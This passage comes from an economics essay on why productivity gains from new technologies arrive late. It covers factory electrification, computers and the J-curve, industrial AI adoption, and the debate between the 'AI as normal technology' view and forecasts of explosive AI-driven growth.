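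In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. A gain of that size is worth far more than a saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

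These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and factories with disappointing results had less reason to send anyone. Still, they suggest that buyers had not known all the benefits of what they were buying. An engineer at a motor manufacturer recalled that the company had promised factories 20 to 60% off their coal bills, and that customers then discovered other savings nobody had promised. So this explanation overlaps with the one about ignorance, because factories had to reorganise before anyone could see what the reorganisation was worth.

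### Did electricity cause the boom of the 1920s?

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show a long delay between the first motors and the rise in productivity. The last three columns are indexes in which 1879 equals 100:

| Year | Electric share of power for machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital | Power capacity per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 | 75 |
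| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | 76 |
| 1919 | Overtook steam by 1920 | 187 | 49 | 71 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 | 96 |

Output per hour grew by a little over 1% a year from 1899 to 1919, then by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by under 1% a year for three decades, and by over 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

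The last column is the best evidence that unit drive contributed to the rise in productivity. Giving each machine its own motor requires much more capacity for the same equipment, so the ratio of capacity to equipment should rise as unit drive spreads. The ratio hardly changed for 30 years while factories replaced engines with motors, then rose by more than a third in the same decade that productivity rose.

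However, we can't tell from a single national boom which of several changes caused it. Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s, which gave factories another reason to save labour. Managers were also changing how they organised production. David and Wright treat the motors, the new management and the decade's economic conditions as reinforcing one another. They compare the United States with Britain and Japan to see how much the result depended on local circumstances. Combining these causes makes the explanation more believable but harder to test, because nobody knows how much productivity would have risen with the motors alone.

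The evidence from the 1930s is also inconclusive. Power capacity per unit of capital rose by another 36% between 1929 and 1937, yet output per hour grew by only 2% a year. The Depression explains at least part of the slowdown, and the power ratio rose partly because the stock of capital shrank.

Other critics have accepted the history but rejected the comparison with computers, because they believe electrification and computerisation have little in common. David answers them in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, but he had few cases to argue from. A 40-year lag in one technology is weak grounds for expecting the same lag in another.

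### Why an old factory keeps its shafts

A firm can know about a better layout and still be right not to rebuild. Suppose a new electric factory costs $200,000 and saves $15,000 a year compared with the old one. The return is 7.5%, so an owner who borrows at 8% should keep the old factory. But an owner who needs a new factory anyway pays only the extra cost of the motors. If that is $10,000, the same saving recovers it in eight months. Both owners are responding sensibly to their own costs, as were the farmers who kept their horses while wages were low.

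The technology then spreads as fast as firms build new plants. In 1962, one Maine shoe factory was still using a motor to turn its old shafts.

Old buildings can't be the whole explanation. American factories nearly doubled their total power capacity between 1899 and 1909, so their owners had plenty of chances to choose electricity. Devine's figures imply that electric motors made up only about half of the added capacity. Cheap electricity was hard to get, and 60 to 70% of motor capacity in that decade ran on power that factories generated themselves. Part of the delay was therefore a wait for better and cheaper technology, and rebuilding factories sooner would have gained less.

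### Computers and the inventions users must make

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Large American firms had used computers for decades by then, but output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein offered part of an answer in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996). A computer maker sells a general machine, and each customer then has to work out what to do with it, write or adapt software, and change jobs and procedures to fit. The two economists called this work co-invention. They studied the move from mainframes, the large central computers of the time, to networks of smaller machines. Many of the organisations with the most demanding uses, which might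 seem to have had the most to gain, moved late because they had the most to reinvent.

Co-invention helps explain why falling prices did not bring faster results. If a computer costs $100,000 and the work of fitting it into the firm costs $900,000, halving the price of the computer lowers the total by only 5%. Co-invention also gives firms another reason to wait for others to adopt first.

With Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, Bresnahan then looked for firms that had done this work. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002) combined data on computers and output at a few hundred large American firms with a survey of how they organised work. Firms with more computers tended to employ more skilled staff, use teams and leave more decisions to the people doing the work. The link between computers and higher output was also stronger in firms that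 organised work this way. But the study did not assign computers or teams to firms at random, so good managers may have chosen both. The survey also recorded how firms organised work only once, so it could not show what happened when a firm changed.

Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, nearly twice as fast as before. Growth then fell back to about 1.3% a year over the next decade.

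The rise came when the theory predicts, and the later fall does not contradict the theory, because a better way of organising work raises the level of output only once. If it adds 12% and takes nine years to spread, growth is about 1.3 percentage points higher for those nine years and then returns to normal. But some of the rise came from the computer industry, which was making much better machines for the same money. That would have raised national productivity even if no other firm had reorganised.

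### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use this idea to explain why official productivity figures can mislead during such a change. For example, a firm's 100 employees might make goods worth $10 million a year. The firm buys new software and, for two years, moves ten employees from production to redesigning the work and training their colleagues, so sales fall to $9 million a year. In the third year the ten return to production, and the new way of working raises output to $11.5 million. For simplicity, this example leaves out the price of the software.

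Official figures count the goods and the employees. They leave out the redesigned way of working, although the firm has spent $2 million worth of labour on it and will use it for years, as it would a machine. Suppose that using a machine of that value would cost $400,000 a year in interest and wear. Counting the redesign first as something the firm produces, and later as something it uses, gives a different picture:

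| Year | Goods made | Redesign and training | Official productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | None | 100 | 100 |
| First | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| Second | $9 million | $1 million | 90 | 100 |
| Third | $11.5 million | None | 115 | 111 |

The official figure falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, ending above where it started, so its graph is shaped like a J. On the fuller count, productivity holds steady and then rises by 11%.

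The error in official growth in any year is roughly

true growth − official growth = (ΔI − rΔU)/Y

where Y is measured output, ΔI is the change in unmeasured investment since the previous year, ΔU is the change in the stock of unmeasured capital in use, and r is the yearly cost of using a dollar of that capital. In the first year ΔI is $1 million and no new capital is in use, so official growth is too low by 10 percentage points. In the third year investment falls by $1 million and capital worth $2 million comes into use at an r of 0.2. The formula then makes official growth too high by about 16 points, close to the 17 in the table.

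So official statistics understate growth only while unmeasured investment is rising fast. A firm that spends the same $1 million on redesign every year has permanently lower measured output, but its measured growth doesn't keep falling.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to the United States. They estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once they counted the unmeasured investments that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of these investments from the stock market. If each extra dollar of computer assets goes with much more than a dollar of extra market value, the difference may reflect training, software and procedures that the accounts leave out.

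The extra market value may also reflect market power, or hopes that never come true. A dominant firm with a lot of computers can have a high share price because it faces little competition. The 15.9% therefore depends on how much of the extra value one attributes to useful investment.

Even if the estimate is right, it can't explain the whole slowdown after 2004. If the entire gap had opened in the 13 years to 2017, it would have added about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth, less than the fall of about 1.5 points in the growth of output per hour. Some of the gap must have built up earlier, during the computer investment of the 1980s and 1990s, so it explains even less of the later slowdown.

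### American manufacturers that adopted AI

National figures can't show whether individual firms go through a dip and recover. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern among manufacturers, using Census Bureau surveys they had helped design. The study covered systems that learn from data to make predictions or decisions, such as cameras that spot faulty products or software that forecasts when a machine will need repair. The surveys covered 2017 and 2021, before the generative AI tools that more recent surveys ask about.

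Few plants had such systems. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, report that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that the share was far lower after adjusting for how intensively they used it. When asked what was preventing or delaying AI use, 43% of managers named its cost and 28% said they had no use for it.

For the plants that used AI, the researchers combined several questions into an index of AI use. After adjusting for size, equipment, management and other differences, plants one standard deviation higher on the index (a unit based on how much plants typically vary) were 1.33% less productive. Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the loss.

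To get around this, McElheran and colleagues used the managers' answers about obstacles. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use. Their output, adjusted for size and other differences, was about 6.4% lower. If AI use was the only reason for that gap, a one-standard-deviation increase in it would lower the logarithm of output by 0.064/0.083, or about 0.77, a loss of more than half. The same method applied to total factor productivity gives a loss of 44%.

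The 44% is a poor guide to what usually happens. McElheran and colleagues apply it only to the roughly 3% of plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, many of which had few digital records for the software to learn from. The calculation also multiplies a small gap, and any error in it, by 12. Only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise. They may have looked into AI seriously enough to know what they lacked, and may also run better plants. In that case the 6.4% gap would have little to do with AI.

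The researchers checked for this kind of problem in two groups of plants where expertise made no clear difference to AI use: workshops that make small custom orders, and firms with a single plant. The productivity gap was only about 2% and 1%, as one would hope, but the margins of error are wide enough to include 6.4%, so the check is not decisive.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues put the loss at around 60 percentage points and attributed about a third of the loss at older plants to abandoned management routines. By December, they put the loss at 44% and the share due to abandoned routines at older plants at about half.

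A more believable estimate comes from following about 55,000 firms from 2012, when the researchers assume almost none used AI, to 2017. Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of fixed differences between firms, such as a good location. An increase in AI use of one standard deviation was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%. Errors in measuring AI use probably make this figure too small, but it does not depend on how managers interpreted a question about expertise.

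The same firms did better from 2017 to 2021. One standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with about 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in output per worker over the four years. If the productivity figures are comparable, the average surviving firm had regained less than a fifth of what it lost. The estimates imply a gain of almost 2% for the youngest firms, but only about 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm.

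Even these gains may be overstated, because they leave out firms that closed. Suppose ten firms with equal sales adopt a tool, then three close and the other seven increase their sales by 10%. Counting only the survivors shows 10% growth, but the ten firms' combined sales have fallen by 23%. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the later gains less reliably than the early losses, and that their estimates of the gains are probably too high.

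The losses seem to have come from real disruption as well as from investment that doesn't appear in the accounts. In the analysis based on managers' answers, AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, install more robots and employ fewer people. Older plants also dropped useful routines, such as going over performance figures with ordinary workers. These routines resemble some of the practices that consultants had introduced in the Indian textile mills. A plant doesn't benefit later from dropping them or from no longer telling workers its production targets, so some of the dip was not investment.

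### Telling a slow start from a failure

Productivity can fall because a good technology is still in its early years or because the technology is bad. A supporter of the J-curve can therefore answer any disappointing result by saying that the rise is still to come. Electrification is weak support for this answer, because people remember it for having worked. Anyone who gave up on it in 1910 would have been wrong, but many other technologies that disappointed at first continued to do so.

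The theory can be tested if its supporters say in advance which investments they expect and how long these should take. The firms whose productivity dips should be the ones spending time on training and redesign. In the numerical example, productivity falls because ten people stop making goods. If it falls just as much in a firm that didn't move any staff or change anything else, the more likely explanation is that the tool doesn't work well there.

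Firms that combine the tool with reorganised work should also end up ahead of firms that only reorganise. Otherwise all the gains come from the reorganisation, which the firm could have done without the tool. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results on computers are encouraging here, but a trial that gave randomly chosen firms the tool, the reorganisation or both would be much more convincing.

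If the delay is due to rebuilding, new firms should benefit sooner. The young manufacturers in McElheran and colleagues' data did do better than the old ones, which is consistent with old habits causing the losses.

High share prices can't count as success in any of these tests, because they may reflect the same expectation that the tests are meant to check. It is also unfair to allow every technology the 40 years that electricity took. Much of that time was spent improving motors and making power cheaper, while a single factory can reorganise in a few years. Manufacturers that were using AI in 2017 should therefore have had time to recover by 2027. If they are still less productive than similar firms that did not use it, counting firms that closed, their losses were probably not the initial dip of a J-curve.

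## The case that AI will raise growth gradually

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI will pass through the same steps as earlier general-purpose technologies and that its economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

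### Four stages, each with its own limit

The essay separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns the methods into products, which then have to spread. Narayanan later split diffusion into early adoption, when individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit it. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, set out the stages roughly as follows:

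| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Standard tests of AI systems | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of people working with and without the tool | Capable systems are often unreliable, and developers need experience from real use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users take time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
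| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Slow adoption also holds back innovation, because developers learn from users' failures. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive on harder roads and collect better data. That took over two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

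### Safety in consequential work

Epic, an American medical records company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That made sepsis easy to predict in old records, but a new patient is prescribed those antibiotics only after the doctor has spotted the problem.

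Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models, so people doing consequential work are slow to trust those models. They had earlier reviewed about 50 cases in which statistical predictions, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, were used to make decisions about individuals. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods.

Safety may not be the only reason for slow adoption. If a complex model predicts reoffending barely better than a simple one, a court loses little by keeping the simple one. The sepsis tool also doesn't fit the safety explanation well, since hospitals were using it despite the flaw. It is better evidence that a tool can pass its tests and still not be worth using.

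Doctors seem to have started with the safer uses of AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures are weak evidence of what doctors do now, because AI has improved a great deal since.

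### Capable but unreliable

A system that gets 70% of tasks right could be very useful to a firm if it always succeeds at the same 70%, because the firm can hand those tasks over. It could be nearly useless if it instead fails unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, because someone then has to check everything.

In his 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described his team's attempt to measure the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own, separately from their accuracy. The team looked at how consistently agents performed, how well they coped with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could tell when they had failed, and whether their failures were recoverable. Over about 24 months of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage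 points. A ten-point rise removes two thirds of failures if reliability starts at 85%, but only a fifth if it starts at 50%.

Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Narayanan says that, for now, an agent can be general-purpose, work in high-stakes settings, or run without a person, and can combine any two of these but not all three.

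Poor reliability does not by itself imply gradual adoption. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $20 per payment, an agent costs $1, and each mistake the agent makes costs $500. If the agent errs in 5% of cases, the firm loses $6 per payment by switching. At 3%, the firm saves $4, so a small improvement could lead it to switch all its payments at once. Adoption across the economy would still be gradual if the cost of a mistake varied widely. If each mistake cost $50,000, for example, switching would save money only if the agent erred less than once in about 2,600 payments.

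### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Cohen and Levinthal made a similar point about engineers, who have to work at a firm to learn much of what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI developers will have to learn this unwritten knowledge sector by sector, and perhaps one organisation at a time for complex work. Firms may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies, and privacy law may forbid it.

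However, a thousand hospitals could teach their own systems in the same year, so the delay depends on how long each organisation takes as well as on how many there are. A system that picked up unwritten knowledge as quickly as a good new employee might need only months. The argument therefore depends on AI remaining slower than people at learning on the job, or on organisations not letting it try.

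### Organisations that have to change

Even a reliable product may bring a firm little benefit until the firm reorganises, as factories had to before they gained much from electric motors. Narayanan's main recent example is software engineering, where workers have adopted AI agents unusually fast. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and fitting the software into customers' systems.

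Before agents, writing and debugging code took perhaps a third of an engineer's time. If agents did that part instantly and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish 50% more projects. Narayanan thinks the other two parts of the job are, if anything, growing. His opponents dispute that people must keep doing them, since an agent might also learn to test software or ask customers about it.

Executives described a similar problem in late 2026. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck 2026), a report for the news site Axios, quotes Brian Elliott of the workplace consultancy Charter, who says that individuals report gains but their companies see hardly any. He said AI had sped up writing code, but not working out what to do with it. At a dinner for personnel executives, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had achieved.

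Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. That could mean that AI is off to a slow start at these companies or that it does little for them.

Some institutions may take far longer than firms to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

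Peck reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to sell shares to the public. A company that wants investors has little reason to invent obstacles, although such filings usually list every risk the lawyers can identify. The phrase also attributes the difficulty to customers, which suits a seller better than admitting that they may have good reasons to hold back.

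### Law and liability

Doctors who rely on a bad AI diagnosis can be sued for malpractice, and regulators decide which medical devices they may use. The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The 2025 essay predicts that AI will continue to spread slowly in consequential work, partly because of such rules, and that governments will add more when new dangers appear. Regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed.

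Fear of liability was stopping projects in late 2026. Banks worried about hackers and about having to pay if an AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, who helps run the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity". His firm earns money by helping companies through such changes, but he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this fear.

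A bank in this position may be right to refuse. If an agent saves it $2 million a year but creates a 5% yearly chance of a $60 million loss, using the agent would lose the bank $1 million a year on average. Waiting may also make sense if a court will soon decide who pays for such mistakes. The ruling could allow many projects to start at once, as a price cut would, so a legal obstacle can cause a long delay followed by rapid change.

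Narayanan and Kapoor approve of many of these limits. They call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, and their forecast partly depends on governments and professions following their advice. If governments relaxed the rules to get ahead of other countries, adoption could be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

### If AI itself improves much faster

The essay argues that the economic effects will be gradual even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit. Many of the obstacles lie outside the software. AI might design a new drug in a day, for example, but Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years.

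For the same reason, the two computer scientists don't count disappointing models as evidence for their view or breakthroughs as evidence against it. Narayanan thinks that much of AI's economic potential is already available, and that firms would realise it over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving.

The obstacles could change, however. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study how to reduce them. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could replace some drug testing. They still expect the pace to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in AI.

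Narayanan and Kapoor have also qualified their claim. Some AI companies hope for recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. The two argue that this would not remove the obstacles outside the software, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. In 2026 Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. These concessions are sensible, but they weaken the original claim. If every important obstacle lay outside the software, self-improvement would not make Narayanan and Kapoor more likely to be wrong.

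### Agents that work for days

AI agents can now carry out long pieces of engineering alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test based on two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Leading agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main question of each paper, and that paper's authors then graded the result.

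The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both of their papers. A second model in a different set-up failed the same way. Kapoor and colleagues, whose project ran the test, see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. Narayanan thinks knowledge workers are becoming more like crane operators, who direct a machine that does the lifting.

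Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harder to please. The result is also limited to models from mid-2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

The engineering half of the result counts against an earlier forecast. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that Narayanan and Kapoor published in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team in November 2025, predicted that AI would mostly remain a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, until "strong AGI" arrived. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and transforms the world. The statement defined strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do so faster and more cheaply. The agents in this result did engineering work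 unaided for six days, which is a long period by most standards, yet nobody in the debate would call them strong AGI.

### Which explanations the case relies on

The case relies most on the explanation that productivity gains come only after firms reorganise. It also assumes that non-adopters are mostly right, because a tool that is unreliable or creates a risk of lawsuits may not be worth adopting. Narayanan suggests that people who have had little success with AI may know something about its practical limits that the industry doesn't. Ignorance and a shortage of skills matter less in this account, though users do need time to learn. Misaligned incentives hardly feature, although the "resistance to change" that Anthropic mentions could come partly from people who expect to lose by it.

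Better AI would weaken some of these obstacles more than others. More reliable agents would make many refusals to adopt them unprofitable, and agents that learned quickly on the job would need less written down for them. But they could not shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years, or make a legislature change the law. The claim that progress in AI hardly matters is therefore strongest for regulated work and weakest for office tasks where mistakes do little harm.

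### What would prove it wrong

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. This test is clear but comes late, because the economy might already be changing abruptly by the time their view fails it.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan named earlier signs that would count against his view. One would be skills that AI learned in games or simulations carrying over to open-ended work. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also substantially change his views if AI companies began letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums.

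The essay also predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are harder to test than they appear because the trained people may use simple automated tools and, as Narayanan and Kapoor later added, advances in AI can improve their performance too.

Slow adoption today is weak evidence that AI will raise growth gradually, because the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also expects AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would still spread slowly once it existed. A bank halted an AI project in November 2026, as both sides would have predicted.

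## The case that AI could raise growth abruptly

People who expect abrupt growth mostly agree that firms are slow to adopt today's AI, but they doubt that this shows how firms would treat AI that could do a person's whole job. They make three independent arguments. Firms could hire such AI much as they hire people, without the usual work of installing a technology. Standard growth models predict much faster growth once an economy can build its own workers. And AI could improve very quickly even if only a few AI companies used it for research.

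### Hiring instead of installing

The argument about hiring concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) uses the term for a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do. It could found and run companies, do research, learn new skills and control unfamiliar robots after a little practice. Byrnes stressed that no such AI existed yet, and that a language model asked to start a company and run it for years would fail.

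Byrnes argues that AGI will be able to do whatever skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants do to fit into the economy immediately. He is replying to people who expect slow adoption because new technologies take a long time to fit in. An engineer who joins a foreign company reads the manuals, asks her colleagues and works out the rest, without needing a team of specialists to adapt her to the company.

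Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to use AI for industrial design. With today's AI, people have to adapt the system to the work. Many AI researchers expect that other AI systems will eventually do this instead. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it, because AGI would figure out the job itself, as a newly hired designer does.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) repeats the comparison with immigrants and calls slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities", meaning an excuse for what AI still can't do. He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though they struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones and a bad hire is expensive. AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and files within minutes, and a firm happy with one AI worker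 could start another copy. Patel concludes that if firms aren't taking on AI workers, and AI companies' revenue is still small compared with what the world spends on wages, the AI isn't good enough.

He thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who looks at slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a system to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and her job includes many other small tasks like this. A custom system wouldn't be worth building if it cost $20,000 and saved the laboratory $2,000 of her time a year, and the same may be true for every other task she does. AI that could learn each task from an hour's explanation might take over most of them in the same month.

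Patel doubted that this would happen soon. He expected AI to need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, and thought AGI would arrive in "the next decade or two". In his subtitle he calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". So he and Narayanan could agree that the same slow adoption would continue for the next few years, but disagree completely about what comes later.

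### What an AI worker would leave unsolved

AGI would remove some of the obstacles that delayed earlier technologies. A small firm that can't keep an engineer busy could hire an AI engineer for an afternoon. AI that did all of a telephone operator's jobs, not only the switching, could have spared AT&T most of its redesign. The savings might still be modest at first, because firms would be doing the same work in the same way. Factories that simply replaced the steam engine with a motor also had modest savings at first.

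An AI worker would also know about far more tools than any manager does, but the firm would have to believe its advice. If an AI engineer had recommended the new die in Sialkot instead of the researchers, the cutters would still have had the same reason to tell the owner that the die was no good.

This conflict of interest could easily be worse with AI. The cutters feared losing part of a day's pay, whereas workers who have to teach an AI system their job may expect to lose all their pay. The law is also an obstacle, however capable the AI is. An immigrant doctor can get a licence, buy insurance and be sued, but legislators and courts would have to decide who is responsible for an AI doctor. If the AI made fewer mistakes, a hospital would have less to fear from lawsuits, but the hospital would still need permission to use it.

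The immigrant comparison also has a factual problem, because skilled immigrants don't always fit in immediately. *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance*, a summary of research in several countries, finds that they do better at work than people admitted for family or humanitarian reasons, but still face "serious challenges to their economic integration". Once established, skilled immigrants can contribute a great deal. According to *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration*, immigrants make up 16% of American inventors but account for 32% of US innovation since 1990 when their effect on US-born inventors is included.

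Byrnes could answer that AGI would not share all of these difficulties. It would know the language, for example, though employers might distrust it as they distrust unfamiliar foreign qualifications. His argument also doesn't depend on AI workers settling in "immediately". If they took three years, they would still spread far faster than electric motors did.

Patel's claim about current AI is easier to attack. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests imagining that nobody ever made another AI model. If missing capability were the only obstacle to adoption, AI use should soon stop growing. The commentary implies that it would keep growing, since even the best users miss much of what existing models can do. It adds that Patel, when challenged, fell back on saying that AGI isn't here yet, which is a different claim. The objection is good, but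 it hardly affects his forecast, because firms that are slow to use a tool that needs a lot of adapting could still be quick to hire an AI worker that needs none.

### Workers that an economy can build

Growth theory offers a separate reason to expect a jump. Economists often describe production with the equation

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is total factor productivity and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a at 0.3, a typical value, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23. Each further doubling takes twice as many new machines as the last one, but again adds only 23%. Growth from investment alone therefore fades. An economy can turn its output into more machines, but not into more adult workers.

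AI that could do any job would change this, because the economy could then build labour as well. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^a × 2^(1−a), which is exactly 2. Suppose the economy invests a share s of its output in machines and AI workers, in the best proportions, and each dollar's worth of them produces q dollars of output a year. Ignoring wear, output grows at the rate

g = s·q

If s is 20% and q is 1.5, growth is 30% a year, and output doubles every 2.6 years. Growth stays at that rate because the extra workers keep the extra machines productive.

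So far A has stayed the same, but AI workers could raise it by doing research, and any number of people can use a good idea at once. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate for the American economy that implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%, even though good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the machines, the workers and the research then multiplies output by about 2.5. Since q rises along with A, growth of 30% a year becomes about 37% after one doubling of inputs, and continues to rise with each further doubling as long as research keeps pace and nothing else runs short.

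Some inputs, such as land, might run short. If doubling the machines and workers multiplied output by only 1.7, growth would still accelerate, because the 25% gain from research would bring the total to more than 2. The break-even multiple is about 1.6.

### How likely explosive growth is

This feedback between output and ideas is one of three drivers of explosive growth identified by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. Another is how quickly companies could produce AI workers, even without new ideas. The human brain may do the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second. At the prices they used, matching that computing power would cost about $15,000. They calculate that growth could then exceed 30% a year if the economy saved 20% of its output, as some Western countries have done.

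The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match a brain. If it takes ten times as much, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold increase in a little over eight years. But they leave out the cost of robots, and a rush to build AI workers could push up the price of chips.

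Their remaining driver is a temporary jump as AI takes over most tasks. In one of their examples, people still do 10% of the tasks and output rises a hundredfold, though the gain would be far smaller if those last tasks were a severe bottleneck. Annual growth also depends on how long the change takes, since a hundredfold rise works out to 58% a year over ten years but only 12% a year over 40.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen even with such AI:

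| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply | Will it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation will hold AI back | The rewards are huge, and limits get harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land more than sixtyfold | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the biggest gains | Unlikely |
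| AI will be too hard to control or trust | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, such as a quarter | Unlikely |
| Research will prove too hard | More AI workers can raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Official estimates of output have shown little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| People will prefer goods and services from other people | This probably applies to only 5 to 10% of tasks | Very unlikely |
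| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them let an economy build its own labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

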